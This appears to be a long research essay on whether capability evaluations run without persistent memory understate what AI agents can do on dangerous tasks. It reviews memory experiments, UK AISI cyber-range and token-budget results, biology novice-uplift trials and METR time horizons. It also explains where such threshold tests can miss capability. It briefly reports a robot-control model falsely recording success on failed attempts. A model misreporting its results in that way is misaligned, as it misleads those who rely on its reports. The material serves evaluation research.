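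An average success rate of 20% can also hide large differences between tasks. If the agent always breaks into the same one of five networks and never into the other four, more independent attempts won't get it into any of the others. Notes could still help if they gave the agent a way into one of those four.

Memory can also matter within a single attempt if a task has many steps. Suppose an agent must get all ten steps of a task right. With 90% reliability per step, it completes the task 0.9¹⁰ of the time, or about 35%. With 95% reliability, it completes the task about 60% of the time. A tester who looked only at single steps might dismiss the improvement of five percentage points, although it could take the agent past a 50% threshold, which requires only about 93.3% reliability per step.

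This calculation assumes that one mistake ruins the attempt. If the agent can notice a failed step and retry it once, its reliability on each step rises from 90% to 99%, and it completes the whole task about 90% of the time even without notes. Notes that raise first-try reliability to 95% would increase the completion rate to about 98%, but the agent is well past the 50% threshold either way.

It also matters whether the notes help with the hardest step. Suppose the agent succeeds at one step only 10% of the time, with or without notes, while notes raise its reliability on each of the other nine from 90% to 95%. Its overall success rate rises from 3.9% to 6.3%. Mythos 5's lack of original ideas, which helped keep it below Anthropic's threshold for new weapons, may be a similar bottleneck.

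### When a memoryless test is enough

The simplest way for testers to make up for an empty memory store is to put the relevant knowledge in the prompt, since stored notes also reach the model only as text. An expert might write better notes than the model would have.

For this to work, the testers have to know what would help, have it at the time of the test, and fit it into the context window. Knowing what would help can be difficult because a model's best strategy may not be one a person would think of. Redwood Research gives the example of RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks on which agents checked their score about eight times as often as the human participants. Advice based on how the humans worked might have made the agents perform worse.

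Some useful knowledge also doesn't exist until someone has attempted the task. For example, an attacker's notes on a company's network might include which passwords failed and which alarms went off. Testers can build a similar network and let the agent explore it over several sessions, but then the test is no longer memoryless.

Testers can also fine-tune the model, which may bring out more ability than notes can. In METR's experiment, OpenAI's post-training raised GPT-4's success rate by 25 percentage points, far more than METR's own changes to the agent did. If a model still does badly after testers fine-tune it on tasks close to the dangerous one, the released version might do no better even with a full memory store.

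The upper limit holds if the fine-tuned model without notes does at least as well as the released model with them. This is plausible when the model lacks a general skill, such as writing attack code, and the testers have plenty of good examples to train it on. It is less plausible when the model lacks a fact about one laboratory or network. If outsiders can also fine-tune the model, they can combine fine-tuning with notes, which this test does not measure.

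Fine-tuning may also fail to bring out an ability that doesn't come directly from training. Redwood Research imagines a model that learns by updating an internal state as it works. Having learned to do this over a few days, the model might also be able to do it over a month, even if developers couldn't train it on month-long tasks. A model could become good at using months of written notes in the same way, although Redwood's example doesn't cover notes. Testers would find that ability hard to reproduce with a few short training examples.

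Testers can also give the model a long session to learn in. If that session allows as much useful trial and error as a customer's sixty sessions, it may not matter that the model started without memory.

A larger budget helps only if the task gives feedback, the model keeps working and it can still use what it learned hours earlier. The agents in METR's experiment had stopped improving by the time they reached the 500,000-token limit, so a higher limit would have helped them little. joelbkr's *Many Benchmarks Scores Would Appear Much Higher* describes a test that gave newer agents ten hours to improve a language model. Anthropic's Sonnet 4.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5 Codex models stopped after two to four hours on average, although longer runs tended to produce better results. In cases like this, the time limit overstates how much the test let the model learn.

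Even a model that uses its whole token budget can't observe a result that takes longer than the test to appear, such as the outcome of a three-week biological experiment in a test that lasts an afternoon. A simulator could provide faster feedback, but it would have to be accurate enough for what the model learns to apply to the real experiment.

Finally, many dangerous tasks require no knowledge of a particular user or workplace. A known virus spreads the same way whichever laboratory is studying it, and a flaw in a widely used browser is the same on millions of computers. Facts about a user's job or writing style would add almost nothing on these tasks, so a test without them can still be a good guide to what the model can do.

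But practice can still help with a task that needs no local knowledge. An agent that has spent weeks looking for browser flaws may have a library of scripts and a list of approaches that don't work, and both would be useful on the next browser. So testers would also need reason to think that lessons from earlier attempts don't help much.

Together, these methods can supply much of what memory provides. They work least well for attacks on a particular organisation and for long laboratory projects, where the useful knowledge is local, slow to gather and hard for an outsider to predict.

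### The dispute over learning on the job

How much a memoryless test misses also depends on how well AI systems can learn from notes. Patel (2025), who hosts a podcast about AI, spent more than a hundred hours trying to build small AI tools for producing it. He argues that big companies haven't used large language models to transform how they work more because the models lack some fundamental capabilities that human workers have than because managers are cautious. According to Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn*, Patel called the lack of continual learning a "huge huge problem", and Ilya Sutskever, a cofounder of OpenAI who now runs Safe Superintelligence, agreed.

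In *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning*, published in August 2026, Patel doesn't think AI systems can do whole jobs as well as people if text files are all they can carry from one session to the next. Patel compares such a system to a line of students learning the saxophone. One student tries to play, writes down some notes and leaves. The next student, who has never touched a saxophone, starts from those notes.

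The analogy fits some skills better than others. Nobody can learn breath control from a page of notes, but a note can contain a complete, working attack script that someone can run again. A list of failed laboratory conditions is nearly as useful to a new reader as to the person who wrote it. Notes are worst at passing on judgment, such as a feel for which experiment is worth running, and some of the most serious thresholds depend on such judgment.

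Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, and Khurram Javed go further than Patel. In *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, an interview with the investment firm Sequoia Capital, they argue that the world is far more complex than any agent or simulator, so an agent has to keep updating what it has learned. They have founded a company to build agents that learn continuously from their own experience.

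Others think better use of text could be enough. The AI newsletter Interconnects calls continual learning, as Patel presents it, "a systems problem rather than a learning problem". It agrees that current language models are hopeless at this without memory features, but expects that much more context, managed well, would provide most of what Patel wants. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, also doubts that AI needs to learn the way people do. *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Dario Amodei* summarises his view that learning within the context window falls somewhere between short-term and long-term learning in humans.

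If Patel is right, notes add little to what current systems can do, and tests without memory may be fairly close to an upper limit for now. They would become much less reliable once companies released systems that update their own weights from experience. If Interconnects is right, a good memory system could already make a large difference to what a system can do, and a test that leaves it out could greatly underestimate that system.

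Neither view settles whether a particular model is below a threshold, because most thresholds require much less than doing a whole job. An attacker may need the system to succeed only once, and can handle the parts it does badly. The people covered by Anthropic's threshold for existing weapons can also remember what a model told them last week, even if the model can't.

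## Experiments that compare agents with and without memory

The most direct way to measure what stored notes add is to run the same agent on the same tasks with and without them. Researchers have done this with ordinary work, such as sending payments, operating a phone and answering research questions. Notes often raised the agent's success rate, in one case by 25 percentage points. But in several experiments the agent did worse with notes than without them.

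### IBM's test on everyday apps

*How Much Should an Agent Remember?* (Jayaram, Isahagian and colleagues, 2026), by a team at IBM, reports one of the more careful comparisons. It used AppWorld, a benchmark that simulates nine apps, for purposes such as email, payments and shopping, and about a hundred people who use them. The agent carries out a request by writing and running code, and a program then checks the result.

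The agent first worked through practice tasks. After each one, the model wrote one to three short lessons about what to do differently. It then merged lessons that gave the same advice into a single guideline. DeepSeek-V3.2, an open-weight Chinese model, wrote 290 lessons after 147 practice runs and merged them into 191 guidelines. The researchers gave the agent 168 new tasks in the same apps, with or without the guidelines in its context window.

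The agent completed 79.8% of the tasks without guidelines and 89.3% with all 191 guidelines, a difference of 16 tasks. AppWorld also groups variants of a task into scenarios, and the agent completed every variant in 64.3% of scenarios without guidelines and 80.4% with them. On a harder set of 417 tasks, guidelines raised completion from 60.4% to 72.9%.

A short summary of the lessons was much less useful. The team had first asked the model for a small set of highly relevant rules, and the twelve it wrote read well but added only 2.9 points. Of the 191 guidelines in the full set, 144 came from a single lesson each, and a summary tends to drop advice that came up only once. This is a problem for testers who make up for an empty memory store with a page of expert advice in the prompt, because an expert could easily leave out the many small details that produced the larger gain here.

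Five models ran both without guidelines and with all the guidelines they had written themselves:

| Model | Tasks completed without guidelines | With all guidelines | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 39.9% | 51.2% | +11.3 |
| Gemma-4-31B (164 tasks) | 63.4% | 64.6% | +1.2 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 79.8% | 89.3% | +9.5 |
| GLM-5 | 87.5% | 87.5% | 0 |
| GPT-5.5 | 92.3% | 95.2% | +2.9 |

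The weakest model, gpt-oss-120b, did better with fewer guidelines. When software selected about 29 for each task, the model completed 55.4% of tasks on average over two runs, compared with 51.2% when it had all 199. But DeepSeek kept improving as the team added more guidelines. Jayaram and colleagues conclude that the right amount of memory depends on the model.

Guidelines helped most with tasks that a model could already almost do. DeepSeek's completion rate on tasks of medium difficulty rose from 81.2% to 97.9%. The share of the hardest scenarios that gpt-oss-120b completed rose only from 4.8% to 9.5%, even with its best selection of guidelines.

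One guideline backfired, although several separate lessons supported it. Apps often return a long list one page at a time, and the guideline was to keep loading pages until one contained fewer items than the page limit. The agent assumed that the limit was 20, but the app's default was 5. It loaded a first page of 5 items, treated it as the last page and missed the rest, so it failed a task that it had completed without memory. After the team rewrote the guideline by hand, the agent completed the task. IBM's system counts how many lessons support each guideline, but a model that repeats a mistake can produce many lessons that support a bad guideline.

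### Memory that made agents worse

IBM's agent failed one task because of a bad guideline, but a bad memory system can cause far more failures. In *XferAgent*, Li, Bai and colleagues (2026) tested a system that lets several agents share lessons. The system chooses lessons partly by how well agents did on earlier tasks with those lessons in their prompts. The main test was GAIA, a benchmark of questions that require several steps of reasoning and tools such as web search.

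With OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, the agent answered 48.2% of 301 questions correctly without memory and 52.2% with the XferAgent memory system, a difference of 12 questions. The agent did worse with each of five other memory systems than without memory, scoring between 41.9% and 47.5%. With the worst of them, it answered 19 fewer questions correctly than without memory.

Li and colleagues had to adapt the other systems to their setup, so these might do better in the conditions they were designed for. XferAgent was also fragile. Its score fell to 48.2%, the same as with no memory, when the researchers stopped it from using past results to rank lessons, and to 46.8% when each agent could use only its own lessons.

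The phone agent that gained 25 points shows how much can depend on one design choice. The agent, described in *Darwinian Memory* (Mi, Feng and colleagues, 2026), divides a job into short steps and saves the taps and swipes that completed each one. When a similar step comes up later, the agent replays the saved actions. The system gradually deletes recordings that the agent rarely uses or that often fail.

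The researchers tested it on AndroidWorld, a set of 116 tasks across 20 phone apps. The open-weight model Qwen2.5-VL-72B succeeded on 41.0% of tasks without memory and 66.4% with it. Memory raised the success rates of three other models by between 12.4 and 19.0 percentage points. In a test over five rounds, agents with memory tended to succeed more often as recordings built up, while the agent without memory improved little. Qwen2.5-VL-72B reused a recording for about 12% of steps in the first round, and this share later rose to over 30%.

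The agent normally looks for a recording that matches both its goal and the state of the screen when it starts. When Mi and colleagues had it match only the goal, its success rate fell to 29.7%, more than 11 percentage points below that of the agent with no memory. A sequence of taps that works from one screen can easily do the wrong thing from another.

Success can also vary greatly within a single session, depending on the form of the record. *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?* (Zhang, Kweon and Han, 2026) simulates a user who steers an agent through a procurement project over 44 turns. The project has steps such as asking for quotes and choosing a supplier. The user requests them out of order, cancels one partway through and sometimes mentions a finished step without wanting it repeated. The agent succeeds only if it handles every step correctly.

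The researchers ran 128 of these projects, each with ten steps, in each condition. The model was Qwen3-235B, with its option to reason before each reply switched off:

| What the agent had | Projects completed correctly |
|---|---|
| The full transcript | 38% |
| The transcript and an accurate checklist from the researchers | 55% |
| The transcript and a ledger that the agent kept itself | 70% |
| The transcript and passages retrieved from it | 67% |
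| Retrieved passages and the last two exchanges, without the full transcript | 0–2% |

The agent did better with its own ledger than with a checklist that was always right. Zhang and colleagues suggest that writing down the state of a task may affect a model's behaviour more than reading it does. Retrieved passages helped when they were added to the transcript but badly hurt performance when they replaced it, mostly because the agent skipped required steps. Different ways of adding memory to the same model on the same projects could therefore raise its success rate by 32 points or reduce it almost to zero.

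This experiment is weaker evidence about memory between sessions, because an agent with the full transcript already had all the information it needed, and the ledger only organised it. The gain may also be smaller for current models, which usually reason before they answer. With reasoning switched on, Qwen3-235B completed 80% of the ten-step projects from the transcript alone, and the researchers didn't test the ledger with reasoning on.

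### When more experience adds little

A memory store can also grow without the agent getting much better. In *Scaling Teams or Scaling Time?*, Wu, Luo and colleagues (2026) tested two existing memory designs on teams of agents working through a series of coding tasks. For parts of the series, teams with either design did better than teams without memory, but this advantage often grew slowly or levelled off. The researchers argue that the designs saved plenty of information without turning it into procedures the agents could reuse. They built a system that creates such procedures, and it improved results with every model and type of task they tried. Sixty sessions of notes may therefore help an agent only slightly more than ten, or much more, depending on how the system uses them.

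The effect of memory was unclear in a robot experiment. *From Language to Action* (Shaji, Huppertz and colleagues, 2026) used language models to control a simulated robot in a two-room home. The robot had to put three objects in a cupboard and then swap the positions of a mug and a cube. It could search reports from up to three earlier runs. GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek V3.1 improved slightly as the reports built up. Qwen3 Coder improved slightly on the first task but got slightly worse on the second. The robot generally took fewer actions when it had the reports.

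Three of the four models always completed the first task, which left little room for improvement. The reports were also unreliable, because each model judged its own success. DeepSeek recorded a success every time, although it failed about a quarter of its attempts to swap the objects. Shaji and colleagues suspect that false reports like these explain why memory didn't help more.

### Do stronger models gain more?

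Memory would matter more for future tests if stronger models made better use of it. When Anthropic launched Fable 5 in June 2026, it said that access to files that persist between games improved the model's performance at Slay the Spire three times more than it improved that of Opus 4.8, an earlier and less capable model. In this card game, the player fights through a tower and starts again from the bottom after losing, so lessons from one game can help in the next. Fable 5 also reached the final act three times more often.

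Anthropic's announcement doesn't include the number of games or either model's scores with or without memory, so "three times more" is hard to interpret. Suppose memory raised Opus 4.8's score from 10 to 12 and Fable 5's from 30 to 36. Fable 5 would have gained three times as many points, but both models would have improved by 20%.

Fable 5 doesn't have an advantage on every long task. In the model's system card, Anthropic reports results from Vending-Bench 2, in which a model starts with $500 and runs a simulated vending machine business for a year. Fable 5 ended its best run with $5,680, slightly less than Opus 4.8's $5,787. This is a reason not to assume that the Slay the Spire claim applies to long tasks in general. It doesn't contradict that claim, though, because the benchmark has its own way of managing context and Anthropic didn't compare runs with and without memory.

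Stronger models seem to keep better notes. Data Science Dojo's *Claude Fable 5* describes a test in which Anthropic's models answered a series of questions, each in a separate session. Sonnet 4.6 saved its failures and guesses but rarely reread them. Opus 4.7 built a reference document but verified only 7% to 33% of its answers. In its strongest runs, Fable 5 investigated its failures, turned what it had verified into rules and consulted them later. It verified answers to as many as 73% of the questions.

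These figures measure how carefully the models worked, not how much memory raised their scores. BestHub's *Why Prompting Isn’t Enough* describes Continual Learning Bench 1.0, a benchmark that does measure the effect of memory. The benchmark subtracts the score of an agent without memory from that of an agent that can learn across tasks. In one set of tasks, an agent can gradually learn how a database is organised and which units it uses.

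Without such a comparison, it's hard to tell whether good notes make a model perform better or a better model writes better notes. qingze's *I replicated the vision only Pokemon run Anthropic showcased* recounts an example from Anthropic in which models played Pokémon. After 14,000 steps, Sonnet 3.5 had written 31 files, including two near-duplicates about caterpillar Pokémon, and was stuck in the second town. At the same point, Opus 4.6 had 10 well-organised files and had won three gym badges. The files may have helped Opus 4.6, but it would probably have got further than Sonnet 3.5 even without them.

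IBM's results give some support to the idea that stronger models gain more, but only after allowing for how much each model could improve. GPT-5.5 could gain at most 7.7 points, while gpt-oss-120b could gain 60.1. A fairer measure may be the share of failures that the guidelines removed, which was 19% for gpt-oss-120b, 47% for DeepSeek-V3.2 and 38% for GPT-5.5. However, GLM-5 gained nothing despite being stronger than DeepSeek-V3.2 on this benchmark, and GPT-5.5's improvement was only about five tasks, which IBM considers borderline noise.

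The phone experiment also suggests that how well a model performs without memory isn't the main factor in how much memory helps it. Qwen2.5-VL-72B and Seed1.6-VL both completed 41.0% of tasks without memory. Adding memory raised Qwen's score by 25.4 percentage points and Seed's by 15.0.

The same memory may also help one model and hurt another. The Decoder's *AI agents win at Slay the Spire 2* reports on AgenticSTS, an agent that plays the game with a structured memory. Its developers gave two other models an unchanged copy of the memory that Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro had built up over its own games. Neither model won a game, but the average score of Qwen 3.6-27B rose by 84.5%, while that of DeepSeek V4-Pro fell by 18.1%.

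A stronger model can probably make better use of good notes, but the gain also depends on how much room the model has to improve, who wrote the notes and how the system selects them.

### Why the figures are hard to compare

Many of the differences between agents with and without memory are small enough to be due to chance. When Jayaram and colleagues repeated identical runs with DeepSeek, about 32 of the 168 tasks changed from success to failure or the reverse, although the total number of successes barely changed. They therefore treat any difference of less than about five tasks as noise.

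In an even clearer example from the XferAgent experiments, Li and colleagues changed two settings in a test on 45 questions. The changes turned out not to affect which lessons the agent received, but its score still ranged from 46.7% to 57.8%, a difference of five questions.

Long games are expensive to run, so the samples are often even smaller. AgenticSTS won 6 of 10 games, while two public agents that used the same Gemini model and kept a growing transcript each won 0 of 5. TechFeed reports that these agents also differ from AgenticSTS in how they make and group decisions, so memory may not explain the whole gap. The developers have tested only one of the game's characters.

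Ten games per condition would not settle whether the notes helped, even if the agents were otherwise identical. If an agent won 6 of 10 games with its notes and 3 of 10 without them, Fisher's exact test, a standard test for small samples, would give a p-value of about 0.37. This means that a gap at least that large would occur about 37% of the time even if the notes made no difference.

Unequal computation is another problem, as it was in Anthropic's RNA design test. DeepSeek processed about 263,000 tokens per AppWorld task with all its guidelines and 148,000 without them. It had also done 147 practice runs. An agent without memory might have used the extra computation to check its work or try again. However, DeepSeek took only slightly more steps with the guidelines (19.3 per task instead of 18.4), so it didn't improve just by working for longer.

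Extra attempts could explain much more of another XferAgent result. The agents with memory went through the same 165 GAIA questions three times, updating their memory after each answer. The share of questions they had solved at least once rose from 56.4% to 67.9% and then 74.6%. The agent without memory scored 52.1%, but it had only one attempt. It would probably have solved some of the remaining questions on a second or third, as Li and colleagues acknowledge.

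Notes can also help more easily when the tasks repeat. The robot's objects started in the same places every time, and the phone agent could replay actions it had recorded on earlier rounds. This repetition is realistic for an attacker who spends months inside one company's network and sees the same machines every day. IBM's experiment is a better guide to an attacker who moves between companies, because it used new tasks, although the apps stayed the same.

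Agents in these experiments often get better feedback than they would in real use. IBM's system received a pass or fail result from AppWorld for each practice run, and XferAgent used scores from the benchmark to rank its lessons. A real user may not notice a mistake for weeks, or at all. The robot experiment, where the models judged their own success, shows how false information can get into an agent's memory. But some dangerous tasks provide reliable feedback. For example, an attacker usually finds out quickly whether attack code gives access to a computer.

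Researchers also tend to put more effort into their memory system than into the agent they compare it with. IBM nearly drew the wrong conclusion for a related reason, which was that the two agents it compared had different prompts and worked examples. With DeepSeek, IBM's system reached 89.3% and a rival called ACE reached 80.4%, but without any memory the agents scored 79.8% and 72.0%. The two memory systems therefore added similar amounts, 9.5 points for IBM's and 8.4 for ACE.

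The two memoryless agents differ by 7.8 points, almost as much as the gain from memory, so careful prompting could make up for much of what a memoryless test leaves out. Fine-tuning may do the same. On AndroidWorld, UI-Venus, an agent based on a fine-tuned Qwen2.5-VL-72B, scored 65.9% without this kind of memory, while the ordinary model scored 66.4% with Darwinian Memory. The agents differ in other ways, but the results fit the idea that fine-tuning can replace notes when the missing ability is a general skill.

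Some experimental errors hide a real benefit from memory. IBM first tested memory in CUGA, its assistant for business tasks, on 50 tasks and found no significant effect. The team later found that a bug had stopped the software from saving any new notes. After fixing it, they ran the AppWorld benchmark twice with memory and twice without, using the model GLM-5.3-Flash. Average completion was 87.8% without memory and 93.2% with it. With GPT-4.1, the gain was only 1.4 points, which is within the noise.

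A company could make the same mistake in a threshold test. It would report that it had tested the model with memory and found no increase in dangerous capability, when the memory store had been empty throughout.

### What the results suggest about dangerous tasks

None of these experiments tested cyberattacks or weapons development, so their figures can't be used directly as a safety margin for those tasks. On new tasks, the better memory systems mostly added between zero and about 11 points, or 15 with the best selection of guidelines for gpt-oss-120b. The phone agent gained up to 25 points. Poorly designed systems made agents do worse, with losses ranging from a point or two to nearly all their successes.

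The good results matter more than the average for estimating the upper limit of what a deployed system can do. An ordinary customer may be stuck with a memory system that makes the product worse, but a determined attacker can try several, correct bad notes by hand and turn memory off if it doesn't help. The five memory systems that made GPT-5.6 Luna perform worse are therefore only weak evidence that it is safe to test without memory.

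A gain from memory can change a company's decision only if the model is already close to the threshold. IBM's results suggest that notes help most when a model can already do nearly all of a task. If the same is true of dangerous tasks, memory will tend to matter most for models near the threshold, which are the hardest to classify.

How much memory helps also depends on the kind of mistake an agent makes. In IBM's experience, agents on everyday tasks usually fail through errors such as loading a list incorrectly or picking the wrong contact in the right app, and rarely because they lack knowledge. A one-line note can prevent the same error next time. Similar notes could plausibly help an agent break into a network, since that also requires using many tools correctly in a row. They would help less where the main obstacle is scientific judgment.

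## Evidence from cyber, biology and AI research

The thresholds that matter most concern cyberattacks, biological weapons and automated AI research. There is much less evidence about memory in these three fields than for phone agents or office apps, and no published study appears to isolate what a system's stored knowledge adds in any of the three. Researchers have instead let models work for longer, or let people use them for hours or weeks, and measured how much more the models or people could do.

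Results in such studies can improve for at least three reasons. The model may do more computation because it has more time or more attempts. Its users may learn about the subject and how to get good answers. The system may also draw on knowledge it stored earlier, which a memoryless test leaves out.

Suppose a student spends eight weeks learning to grow cells with help from a chatbot, and succeeds in the last week. The student may have learned from seven weeks of mistakes. The chatbot may have written hundreds of pages of advice, some of which happened to be right. Or it may have kept a note of what went wrong the week before. An evaluator couldn't tell which of these happened by looking only at the healthy cells.

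### Longer runs in cyber tests

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, has studied how longer runs affect cyber skills. Many of its tests are capture-the-flag tasks, in which an agent exploits a weakness in a practice system to find a hidden piece of text. AISI limits the total tokens used in each attempt, counting text again each time the model rereads it. If the context window contains 80,000 tokens on average, a limit of 50 million tokens allows only about 625 steps.

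*Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, which AISI published in March 2026 with the security company Irregular, reports that recent models can make good use of 10 to 50 times the usual token budget. The models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Runs with the 50-million limit cost about $10 on average, and the most expensive cost less than $60.

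The token budget also affects how skilled a model appears to be. AISI measures the length of a cyber task by how long it takes a human expert, and estimates the length that a model can complete 80% of the time. In July 2026, AISI's *More compute, more capability* reported that raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased this length from about 2 hours to about 14 for the strongest models. The 14-hour figure is rough, since two months earlier the longest task in the suite took 12 hours and only six tasks took eight hours or more, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*

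AISI also uses cyber ranges, which are practice company networks that an agent attacks in many steps. One range, The Last Ones, has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. No model finished it with fewer than 30 million tokens. In May, AISI reported that a newer version of Claude Mythos Preview had finished it in 6 of 10 attempts and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10. That version of Mythos Preview was also the first model to finish AISI's other range, in 3 of 10 attempts.

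*Cybersecurity Is Proof of Work*, by the blogger Crosley, reports that four publicly released closed models had finished The Last Ones by July, the best of them in 7 of 10 attempts. Kimi K3 had also finished it, in 1 of 10 attempts. Kimi K3 has open weights, so anyone with enough computing power can run it and attach any memory system. But these ranges are easier than many real targets because the networks are small and undefended and the agent starts with access to them.

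### What longer runs suggest about memory

An agent on a long run eventually fills its context window. To avoid this, AISI uses compaction, in which software replaces earlier parts of the run with a summary that the model writes. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) describes a set-up that does this whenever the context passes 130,000 tokens. The rest of the run depends on the summary, much as a later session depends on saved notes.

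Long cyber runs show that current models can build on a written record of their own work. Until late 2025, a larger budget rarely helped, because many models lost track of what they had done and recovered badly from failures. A model that no longer has these problems within a run will probably also make better use of notes between sessions.

But the gains from a larger budget may have little to do with learning. Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* distinguishes between AI systems using more computation on the same task and taking on larger tasks that need more. AISI found that the tokens an agent needs rise with the time a human expert needs, at least for cyber and software tasks. An agent may need 30 million tokens for an attack that would take an expert 20 hours because there is a lot to do. A higher limit would then let it finish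 work that a lower limit would cut off.

The budget results do make it possible to estimate what notes could add by saving work. On AISI's cyber tasks, the success rate rises by about the same number of percentage points each time the budget doubles. Call this number b, and call the budget T. Suppose that notes from earlier sessions save the agent S tokens of exploration, so that it does as well with T tokens as it otherwise would with T + S. The notes then raise its success rate by

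b × log₂(1 + S/T) points.

AISI gives the example of a model that might succeed 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and 30% with 50 million, a gain of about 5.4 percentage points each time the token budget doubles. At that rate, notes that save 1 million tokens would add about 3 points to the success rate with a budget of 2 million, but only about 0.15 points with 50 million.

A large token budget can therefore make up for missing notes if the notes only save a fixed amount of exploration. It is less able to make up for a missing reusable method that halves the tokens needed for every step, because such a method would help as much as doubling the budget, adding 5.4 points at any budget. Extra tokens also can't replace information that the agent has no way to discover during the run.

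McFadyen and colleagues drew on AISI's results for ten models on 71 capture-the-flag tasks. All ten were still improving when they reached the limit of 50 million tokens, so even that budget did not show their full ability. An evaluator who wants to use the token budget as a substitute for memory would need to keep raising it until the scores level off.

Tests with small token budgets also underestimate newer models more than older ones. For models released over the past year, the trend AISI estimates is about 60% steeper with 50 million tokens than with 2.5 million. For example, if the length of task that models can complete appeared to double every four months at the lower budget, it would appear to double every two and a half months at the higher one. Leaving out memory could have a similar effect, but AISI hasn't tested this.

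AISI's capture-the-flag suite may be too easy to measure what memory adds for the strongest models. Mythos Preview completed all six of the longest tasks every time with only 2.5 million tokens, so notes could not have raised its score on them. AISI is developing new ranges, some with active defences, where knowledge from earlier attempts could be more useful because an agent could learn what the defenders notice.

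### Biology trials with novices

AISI suspects that larger token budgets help less when feedback is absent, delayed or noisy. In a laboratory, for example, extra tokens can't make cells grow faster. On HealthBench, a set of medical conversations, McFadyen and colleagues raised the budget from 16,000 tokens to 10 million, and the average score rose by only 0.3 points.

Two large studies measured how much language models help novices with biology that could be misused. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) studied novices working in a laboratory, while *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) gave them problems to solve on a computer.

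| | Hong and colleagues | Zhang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 153 people with little laboratory experience | 57 biology novices, 47 of them with backgrounds in science, technology, engineering or maths |
| Control group | Internet without language models | Internet without language models |
| Assignment | Random | Random for the 47; the other 10 alternated between having models and not having them |
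| Duration | 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks | Up to 13 hours for the longest tasks; the 10 worked on several tasks over two months |
| Main result | 5.2% completed the core tasks with models, 6.6% without | 4.16 times as accurate with models |
| Chat history and memory | Not stated | Not mentioned in the main description of the methods |

The five tasks in the laboratory trial together represented the work of making a virus from its genetic sequence, with a harmless virus as a stand-in. The main measure was how many people completed three core tasks, but too few did in either group for the comparison to be very informative. The group with models did better on some smaller measures. For example, 68.8% of them succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3% of the control group, though the p-value of 0.059 was slightly above the usual cut-off of 0.05. The group with models also succeeded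 about six days sooner.

Hong and colleagues combined the tasks in a statistical model and estimated that access to language models makes a novice about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task of this kind. The 95% interval runs from 0.74 to 2.62, so access could have reduced the chance of success by about a quarter or more than doubled it.

Both groups practiced for eight weeks and could attempt each task as often as they liked. Because the researchers assigned people at random, ordinary practice can't easily explain a difference between the groups. But the comparison can't separate the effect of advice a model gave on one day from the effect of anything the system remembered from earlier days.

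Hong and colleagues describe the devices, the models and the blocked websites in detail. They don't say whether participants could reopen old conversations or whether the chat products' memory was on, so the result is hard to apply to products with memory. If memory was off, such products might help novices more than the trial suggests, but if it was on, the modest result already includes its effect. Participants also kept laboratory notebooks and may have copied earlier results into new conversations.

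Memory might reduce some of the problems in the trial. Many participants found it hard to use the models effectively, and 40% of those with access never uploaded an image for a model to analyse. A system that already had details of the user's equipment and recent failures would need less skilful prompting. But the models often gave wrong DNA sequences and recommended the wrong materials. More information about the user would not fix those errors, although a record of failed orders could stop the system from repeating them.

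Participants who used more tokens were also not significantly more likely to succeed at growing cells, even though usage ranged from almost none to 1.4 million tokens over the eight weeks.

Models helped far more in the computer-based study. Zhang and colleagues could compare novices using models with experts who had only the internet on four sets of tasks, and the novices did better on three. But the models often scored higher alone than novices did using them. In those cases, the main problem was how people used the models, and it isn't obvious that stored notes would have solved it.

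Zhang and colleagues gave participants a new document for notes on each task, so the set-up carried little written work from one task to the next. But the ten people who alternated between working with and without a model could still remember what they had learned. If a model taught one of them some virology on Monday, that person could use it on Tuesday's task without a model. This would make the models look less useful than they were.

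People in both studies used models from around mid-2025, such as OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst case, and models have improved a lot since. By June 2026, Anthropic thought Mythos 5 without its safeguards could materially improve a well-resourced expert team's chances of developing a new biological weapon. It also thought the model might already be able to replace world-class experts in a few areas.

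### Time horizons and knowledge of a project

For software and AI research, METR measures agents by the difficulty of the tasks they can complete. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR first finds out how long each of more than a hundred tasks takes a skilled professional, mostly by paying people to do them. An agent then attempts each task six times. METR fits a curve that relates the agent's chance of success to the time a person needs, which can be written as

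P(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β).

Here t is the time a person needs for the task, and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The agent's 50% time horizon is h, because the formula gives a 50% chance of success when t equals h.

GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest, so the horizon doesn't mean that it had an even chance on every task of that length. Newer models have reached the limits of the test. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, it warned that it could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours with its current tasks.

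The agent's six attempts are independent, so it can't carry lessons from one to the next. A time horizon measures the agent against the people METR times, who also start without knowledge of the project. METR compares these people to new hires or freelance contractors, and says that someone who already knows a project would usually do equivalent work faster.

This can make an agent look either more or less useful than it would be in a real job. Suppose fixing a bug takes a newcomer four hours and the project's maintainer one. METR would count it as a four-hour task, but an agent that fixes it saves the maintainer at most an hour. But the agent also started as a newcomer, and with good notes on the project, it might fix bugs that would take a newcomer much longer than four hours.

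If we set β to 1 for simplicity, the formula gives an agent with a two-hour horizon a 1/(1 + 4/2), or 33%, chance of fixing the bug. If notes made the bug as easy for the agent as a one-hour task, its chance would rise to 1/(1 + 1/2), or 67%. This estimate assumes that notes help an agent as much as years of experience help the maintainer, which is probably too generous.

### METR's trials with experienced developers

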